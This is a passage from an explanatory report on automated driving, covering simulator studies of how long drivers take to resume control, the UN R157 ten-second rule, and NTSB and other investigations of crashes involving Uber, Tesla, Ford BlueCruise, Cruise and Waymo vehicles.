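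Noticing the lorry is the driver's job at Level 2 and mainly the system's job at Level 3. If neither notices it, the time taken to notice it has no upper limit, and quick reactions don't help.

### Inside a takeover experiment

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested 57 people in a simulator with three large screens, after ten minutes of practice. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour while each participant did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position.

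Between 30 and 60 seconds later, the participant heard three beeps and saw a message on the windscreen to take over. The car was 7 seconds from a collision ahead, and the participant had to move into the left lane, pass the obstruction and move back. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and easier or harder versions of the memory task. The researchers recorded the first deliberate steering or braking, the hardest braking and the closest approach to a collision. They also asked participants how risky each takeover had felt.

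This design lets researchers change one condition at a time, but it makes the driver's job unusually predictable. Participants know an alarm will sound within a minute or so, whereas a driver on a long motorway trip may go for hours without one. Participants are also sober and at no risk of injury.

The alarm in these experiments also always works. In a silent failure, the system makes a mistake without issuing a takeover request. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* notes that earlier studies had examined only a few such scenarios. A takeover experiment with an alarm therefore measures the second term of the timing condition but mostly leaves the first untested.

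### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

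To find out what makes drivers slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert and unoccupied | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning | 1.41 seconds faster |
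| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of practice affects how to interpret the whole literature, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. A driver who faces one emergency in ten years will probably respond more like a participant on the first trial than on the ninth.

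The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. Drivers take longer to respond when the time budget is longer. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly drivers can take over from how quickly they have reason to. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they touch the controls. A slow takeover in a calm situation therefore doesn't show that the driver would be equally slow in an emergency.

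Drivers can be very slow to take back control when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system, then asked them to take over in non-urgent conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading were slower on average, and their times varied more. The researchers warned that a 7-second deadline, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during a routine handover and endanger others.

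A driver who takes over quickly may still do it badly. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. Takeover time doesn't reflect this, because it ends at the driver's first deliberate action, whether or not that action was right.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Distances show how much road the differences in takeover time use up.

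| Takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds (shortest average in Zhang and colleagues) | 23 metres |
| 2.72 seconds (mean of the averages) | 91 metres |
| 19.79 seconds (longest average) | 660 metres |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton) | 857 metres |

Two groups of drivers can have the same average takeover time but very different chances of crashing. For example, everyone in one group might take exactly 3 seconds, while in the other 95% take 2 seconds and 5% take 22, which also averages 3. If the car gives 10 seconds' warning, everyone in the first group takes over in time, but 5% of the second group don't.

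Real takeover times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some information about the slow drivers. But it leaves out the worst cases, the participants who never responded, because they had no takeover time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results can't establish a safe time budget. The driver who crashes may be beyond the 99.999th percentile of takeover times, perhaps because they have fallen asleep. Only one takeover in 100,000 is that slow, so a study of 50 people will almost certainly miss it. A fleet whose cars issued a million takeover requests a year would have about ten.

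### Too little time and too much

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, concluded that no fixed time budget suits all drivers and situations. Studies that tested particular budgets recommended ones ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Carmakers could allow for slow drivers by giving everyone a longer budget, but one study found that 7 seconds, which suited cars travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour, was too long at 80. Another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

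Experiments most often give drivers 7 seconds to take back control. When Liang and colleagues gave 57 drivers that long in a simulator, they braked harder and came closer to colliding in heavier traffic. The drivers also felt less satisfied and more at risk, although the car had given them the same warning as on an empty road.

Drivers use less than half of a typical recommended time budget to take over control. In their review, Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended. Takeovers took 2.65 seconds on average, which left 6 seconds for the manoeuvre. In their simulator experiment, drivers also performed best with about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over.

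A very early warning has drawbacks too. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may think it is a false alarm and go back to reading. The review proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as warning time increases and then getting worse. This is a hypothesis that the reviewers want others to test, and its outcome measure combines safety with comfort and efficiency. By their account, safety stays high well past the peak, so the decline is mostly in convenience unless drivers begin to ignore the requests.

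### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Drivers using Level 2 assistance usually step in without any request. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers, each with video and vehicle data from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after the system switched off. About two-thirds of the recordings come from factory-fitted systems and the rest from openpilot. They excluded takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and red lights, which left 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane.

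In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the safety margin as time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the closing cases, this margin fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The typical conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

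The margin can shrink even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, the car will stop closing with 5 metres to spare. The time to collision still drops to about 2.2 seconds on the way, because at first the gap shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. Wang and Zhou say the pattern also depends on the vehicle's dynamics and on what the car in front does, so human delay alone can't explain it.

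Their data do show why it is misleading to time a takeover only up to the driver's first action. In almost two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often kept growing after the driver began to act. The researchers reviewed 749 of the most critical cases and labelled 323 as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

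Like disengagement counts, these data leave out the occasions when a driver should have stepped in and didn't.

### Why supervision gets worse as automation gets better

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator's manual skills fade without practice, and someone who isn't running the plant knows less about its current state. More reliable automation makes both problems worse, since the operator practises less and steps in only when something unusual has happened.

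Bainbridge drew on vigilance research, which studies how well people watch for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for much longer than half an hour.

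In a study of complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several flight-simulator tasks at once and automated one of them. The volunteers caught fewer of the automation's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. Similarly, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people supervising a car tend to pick up their phones, and their minds wander even if they don't. They then need time to work out what is happening around them, which adds to the first term of the timing condition.

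Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours and its driver catches 99% of them, so an error causes harm once every 10,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system until it makes an error only once every 1,000 hours, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80% of them. An error now causes harm once every 5,000 hours, twice as often as before, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how far supervision declines. If the driver still caught more than 90% of the errors, the better software would reduce harm.

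Researchers disagree about whether more automation generally makes people perform worse when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that people with more automation did better while it worked and worse when it failed, especially once the machine chose actions instead of only analysing information. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no such trade-off among trained operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to skilled professionals. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested the trade-off. The laboratory results may apply better to drivers than to plant operators, because most car owners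 have no training in supervising automation and no colleague beside them.

Drivers can also fail to act in time while they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable assistance system for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duties, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object.

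In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) analysed the videos from this experiment step by step. Some of the drivers who crashed looked surprised but never put their hands on the wheel, and others steered too late. All of them had reported high trust in the system. In interviews, drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the object. They had seen the danger in time but hadn't realised that they had to act themselves.

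### What does the 10-second rule guarantee?

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The original version, in force since January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). Two years later, the UN (2023) brought into force a version that raised the limit to 130. While a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, is active, the car must suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself.

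Except after a severe failure, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the transition demand starts before it may begin this stopping manoeuvre. At 130 kilometres an hour, it covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. If it then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the normal intended maximum under the regulation, it needs about another 163 metres to stop, bringing the total to more than half a kilometre.

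A car can give 10 seconds' warning of a motorway exit that appears on its map, but not of a mattress that falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to brake or swerve. This leaves urgent corrections to the car and the rest to the person, which is sensible if the car detects the hazard.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues, but less than half the slowest time in Eriksson and Stanton. Pipkorn's tests on public roads were more realistic. Thirty people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat operated it with a second set of controls. Participants could read or use their phones, and each received four takeover requests. They all switched off the automation within ten seconds.

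But the drivers didn't always know what was happening on the road when they took back control. After 72% of the requests they looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared, and about 5% of participants switched off the automation without looking ahead at all. The drivers' attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. A driver can therefore meet a 10-second deadline and still be poorly prepared for the next hazard.

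At Level 2 the driver has no such grace period. A separate UN regulation, number 171, covers these systems and keeps the driver responsible throughout. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, wants regulators to define the "fallback user" clearly and not to make users responsible while the system is driving.

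### Can better design keep the driver ready?

Driver monitoring is the most direct remedy for inattention. A camera can track the driver's eyes, and sensors in the steering wheel can detect hands. With these, the car can detect a driver who has fallen asleep or is reading a phone and sound an alarm before anything goes wrong. This shortens the time drivers take to notice a problem, and it may also prevent some of the very slow takeovers that an average doesn't show.

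The test-track crashes show the limits of this remedy. A camera would have rated the 21 drivers who crashed as attentive, because they were looking straight at the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either, because they began to steer at about the same time as drivers without the requirement. Monitoring might work better if it looked for signs of misplaced trust. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the test-track drivers and identified three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that could help predict who would crash. But predictions fitted to one staged hazard may not carry over to others.

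False alarms are another problem. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers complained that the car prompted them to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already on it. One said the system could switch itself off for this reason, which would return control to a driver who wasn't expecting it. Regulators are still gathering evidence, and in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025), the American road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on a planned study of monitoring in Level 2 cars.

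*Adaptive automation* contrasts two ways a car can respond to a distracted driver. In the first, the car drives and forces the person to take over if they stop paying attention, which hands control to someone who has just shown that they aren't ready for it. In the second, the person drives and the automation steps in when they look away. This keeps the driver's skills in use and doesn't require anyone to watch a machine for hours, but it gives up much of the convenience that people buy automation for.

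Adaptive time budgets address a different term of the timing condition, the amount of warning the driver gets. In Liang and colleagues' version, the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current traffic and adds a few seconds for the manoeuvre. Someone reading on an empty road might get 12 seconds, and someone already watching the road might get 8. The prediction has to be accurate for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict. The car must also detect the problem early enough. At 130 kilometres an hour, a 15-second budget requires detecting it about 540 metres away, which may be possible for a closed lane on a map but not for a pedestrian behind a parked van. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors or warnings sent between vehicles.

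The third reply is a car that can stop without help. This protects against a driver who never responds, even with a louder alarm or more time. But stopping can still create a hazard if it leaves the car in a motorway lane, and the car begins to stop only if the system detects that something is wrong. As this ability improves, the person also becomes less necessary, until the car is a Level 4 vehicle.

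### Is partial autonomy harder to control than either extreme?

Pipkorn also ran the test-track hazard with the driving split differently between driver and car. In one version, adaptive cruise control managed the speed while the driver steered. In another, drivers could stop watching the road for 30 minutes, and the car then issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach the object. At either timing, the request came before the car in front moved aside.

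| Before the hazard appeared | Warning | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver steered and cruise control managed the speed | None | None |
| The system steered and managed the speed while the driver supervised | None | 21 of 76 |
| The system drove and the driver didn't have to watch | Request 9 or 18 seconds ahead | None |

The middle arrangement did worst, even though the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The task was the same each time, so its scope can't explain the difference, and neither can a simple scale on which more autonomy means less control. Drivers who were steering or had just been asked to take over knew that avoiding the object was up to them, but many of those supervising thought it was up to the car.

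This comparison has weaknesses. The participants were all Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving, and the supervised drives came from a separate experiment. More importantly, the unsupervised drivers got their warning before the object was visible. The results support giving drivers timely warnings, but they don't show what would happen if a Level 3 system missed the object, as in the earlier ladder example.

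Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how often the system detects hazards early enough for the driver to take over. Suppose that every hazard a Level 3 system missed ended in a crash because the driver wasn't paying attention, and that every timely takeover request prevented one. For hazards like this one, the Level 3 car would crash less often than the supervised car if it missed fewer than 28% of them (21 out of 76).

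A driverless car avoids the confusion over who should act, but its software still has to detect the problem and bring the car to a safe state before the harm occurs. If the software starts too late, there is no driver to intervene.

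## What do crash investigations find at fault?

Experiments on takeovers leave out much of what goes wrong on real roads, such as drunk drivers and companies that don't check on their staff, but crash investigators can take all of it into account. From recorded data, they can often reconstruct to a fraction of a second what the software detected and what the person was doing, and work out why no backup stopped the car.

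In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates a small number of road crashes in great detail. It names a probable cause and contributing factors, then recommends changes that companies and regulators aren't required to adopt. It doesn't assign fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

Four NTSB investigations and one by a law firm cover six incidents between 2018 and 2026. All the systems only drove, so none could have had a narrower task. But their makers could have limited them to fewer roads or lower speeds, given them less autonomy, or arranged better supervision, any of which might have prevented a particular crash.

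### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was on its second lap of a test route, with an operator in the driver's seat.

The automated driving system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

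| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
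| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and, with no record of movement, usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Until the last moments, it did not predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

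The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually.

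Full braking would still have helped when the software detected the emergency. Police found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By rough arithmetic, it needed about 21 metres to stop and had about 22 left. Even if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 15 miles per hour instead of 39.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. The company said they were incompatible with its driving system at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. A camera in the car shows she was looking down towards her phone for much of the approach. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

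The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

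Uber had already confined the system to an operating domain far narrower than an ordinary driver's, although excluding night driving as well might have prevented this crash. The software would engage only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, and the company excluded highways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 miles per hour. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

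Better supervision would have been a more direct remedy. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). It also had the means to check whether operators were watching the road but didn't use them properly.

Better software might also have been enough. Uber later changed its system to keep an object's history when the classification changed, and told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This shows that the same car, doing the same task with the same autonomy, could have been much safer. But engineers can design for a crash they already understand, so we can't tell from this how the new software would have handled the next unfamiliar case.

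### Tesla's Autopilot in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X was travelling along a motorway in Mountain View, California, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. As it approached a left-hand exit, it moved into the paved triangle between the exit and the main lanes. It then hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car into the triangle because of Autopilot's limitations, and the driver not responding, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The NTSB added that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring had made it easier for him to stop paying attention. His injuries were worse because nobody had repaired a crash cushion in front of the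 barrier after an earlier collision.

Tesla used the force drivers applied to the steering wheel to judge whether they were paying attention. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* adds that the car's collision-avoidance systems weren't designed to detect the crash cushion, so the driver got no warning.

The NTSB had already investigated a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. The car had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes Autopilot was on. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to look away. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the agency asked carmakers to monitor drivers effectively and to block partial automation in conditions it wasn't designed for. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had never responded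 to the recommendation on keeping drivers attentive.

The second recommendation would have narrowed the operating domain, but confining Autopilot to motorways wouldn't have prevented the Mountain View crash, which happened on one. A finer rule, such as one requiring the driver to steer near left-hand exits, might have prevented it, but someone would first have had to learn that Autopilot had trouble there. Better driver monitoring wouldn't have required anyone to predict where Autopilot would fail, though it would have had to get the driver to look back at the road in time.

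### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on selected motorways, provided they keep watching the road. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed within nine days while using it, killing three people in other cars. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers both crashes.

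In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night. The Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Ford was travelling at about 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45 when it hit the rearmost of two stationary cars. The drivers of both stationary cars died. In both crashes, the recorded data show no braking or steering by the Ford or its driver before impact.

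In each case, the driver ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary vehicle. The one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Researchers had staged almost the same sequence on a test track, where 21 of 76 supervising drivers crashed.

Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 miles per hour. At long range, the system may misclassify a sign or bridge as a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily could cause a rear-end crash. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it worked only if the camera and radar both detected the obstacle with confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of such systems to react in conditions like these.

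Drivers could still use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 miles per hour. Above 65, the driver's attention was almost the only protection against hitting a stationary car at night.

The system that monitored the driver's attention had two flaws. It gave its first alert only after a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, during which a car at 75 miles per hour covers about 168 metres. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away for four and a half seconds, look up for half a second, and repeat this indefinitely without triggering an alert. The system also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

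In San Antonio, the NTSB found that the driver failed to respond because they were distracted, probably by the car's navigation screen, and relied too much on BlueCruise. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk. In Philadelphia, alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and she was probably using her phone. The NTSB also blamed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-control feature properly with BlueCruise.

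That feature could adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without turning it on. Even when it was on, they could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 miles per hour. A car has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy at 72 miles per hour as at 45. The NTSB thought that at the lower speed, Ford's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

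A narrower operating domain might well have helped here. Ford could have switched off hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced limits, or capped it at 65 miles per hour, a speed at which cruise control could still respond to a stationary car it had detected. The NTSB praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways, but both crashes happened on those motorways, so the restriction did not cover the conditions that mattered most.

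The NTSB also recommended driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances away from the road, and emergency braking that drivers can't disable while BlueCruise is on. It considered warnings less effective than designs that keep drivers involved. For example, drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that centres the car less precisely in its lane.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

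On 2 October 2023, a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless Cruise car beside it. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the report and the analysis in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

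The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car tracked her but kept accelerating, because it predicted she would be clear of its lane by the time it arrived. Its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't account for that possibility.

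The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car sent a braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Cruise nevertheless wrote in its blog post announcing the findings that the car "unavoidably struck her".

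The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with the woman underneath, and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would normally have been sensible. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout the incident. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour before a spinning wheel made the system slow to a stop. Had the wheel not spun, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

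Exponent found no hardware or software that failed to work as designed, but the design couldn't handle what had happened. A manoeuvre intended to bring the car to a minimal risk condition caused the second part of the harm, so an automatic backup can itself be a source of error when it acts on wrong information about the situation.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. That requirement would have reduced the car's autonomy only just after a collision, and waiting would have had almost no downside. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

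A narrower operating domain would have helped less. The car was in a permitted area and traveling well below the 25-mile-per-hour limit. Even if Cruise had kept it to quieter streets, other drivers there could still have been careless.

Quinn Emanuel said the Nissan's driver had caused the accident, but its main findings concern what happened afterwards. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event but didn't mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but had so far found no evidence that Cruise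 intended to mislead them.

This investigation is less independent than the NTSB's. The law firm didn't interview the regulators or review the safety of the cars. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included General Motors, and that the firm reported nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Still, people can correct a fleet only if they know what its cars have done, and the firm's account of that issue reflects badly on its own clients.

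### Waymo and the school bus

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop when a bus is signaling this way. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

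The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it released this preliminary account in March. But the account shows how human help can make an automated system less safe, because the car's initial response was correct and a person reversed it. Remote assistance helps only if the assistant judges the scene better than the software does, and Waymo's design allowed one wrong answer to override the car's cautious response.

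Waiting for a bus whose signals were off would have delayed the car slightly, whereas driving past a loading bus could have killed a child. Waymo could have required a second opinion before the car moved, or kept the car stopped for as long as it detected the stop arms.

A narrower operating domain would more certainly have prevented the incident. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and the company refused. By his rough estimate, Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He doesn't show the calculation, so the figure is only a guide.

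Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with a software update for 3,067 vehicles, for which it filed a recall in December 2025. On 9 November 2026, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to see whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, but that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

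### The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla sells a more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive on city streets but requires the driver to watch the road. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA, which can seek recalls, opened an inquiry into traffic violations that occurred while the system was engaged. The inquiry covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

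When its investigation began, NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Some of these cars had first come to a complete stop, according to an NHTSA finding reproduced by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. A driver who sees the car stop for a red light may not expect it to set off again before the light changes, and would have little time to react. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

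The inquiry has moved slowly. In January 2026, Tesla told the regulator that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In March it asked for more time to answer two questions, and the regulator extended that deadline to 13 April (NHTSA, 2026). This appears to be the latest published step, and it leaves open whether the system has a defect. NHTSA has upgraded a separate inquiry, into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, to a more advanced stage called an engineering analysis. It did so after counting nine incidents, one of them fatal.

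A newer NTSB case shows the opposite kind of failure. In July 2026, the agency confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving before a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The ability to override a car lets a person correct its errors but also introduce new ones.

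### Which factors failed?

The table covers the six incidents in the five main investigations. The last column shows whether each system was operating where its makers allowed it to.

| Incident | Error by the system | Why no person corrected it | Why no machine corrected it | Within the maker's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tempe, 2018** | Misclassified a pedestrian and mispredicted her path | The operator was looking towards her phone | Uber had delayed its own emergency braking and disabled Volvo's | Yes |
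| **Mountain View, 2018** | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | The driver was probably playing a phone game | The collision-avoidance system wasn't designed to detect the crash cushion | Yes |
| **San Antonio, 2024** | Didn't respond to a stationary car | The driver was probably using the navigation screen | Emergency braking didn't activate | Yes |
| **Philadelphia, 2024** | Didn't respond to stationary cars | The driver was impaired and probably using her phone | Emergency braking didn't activate | Yes, although the driver was speeding |
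| **San Francisco, 2023** | Misread a collision and moved off | The car didn't wait for remote staff | The backup manoeuvre did the harm | Yes |
| **Austin, 2026** | Passed a school bus after stopping for it | The remote assistant gave the wrong answer | The car accepted the answer | Yes |

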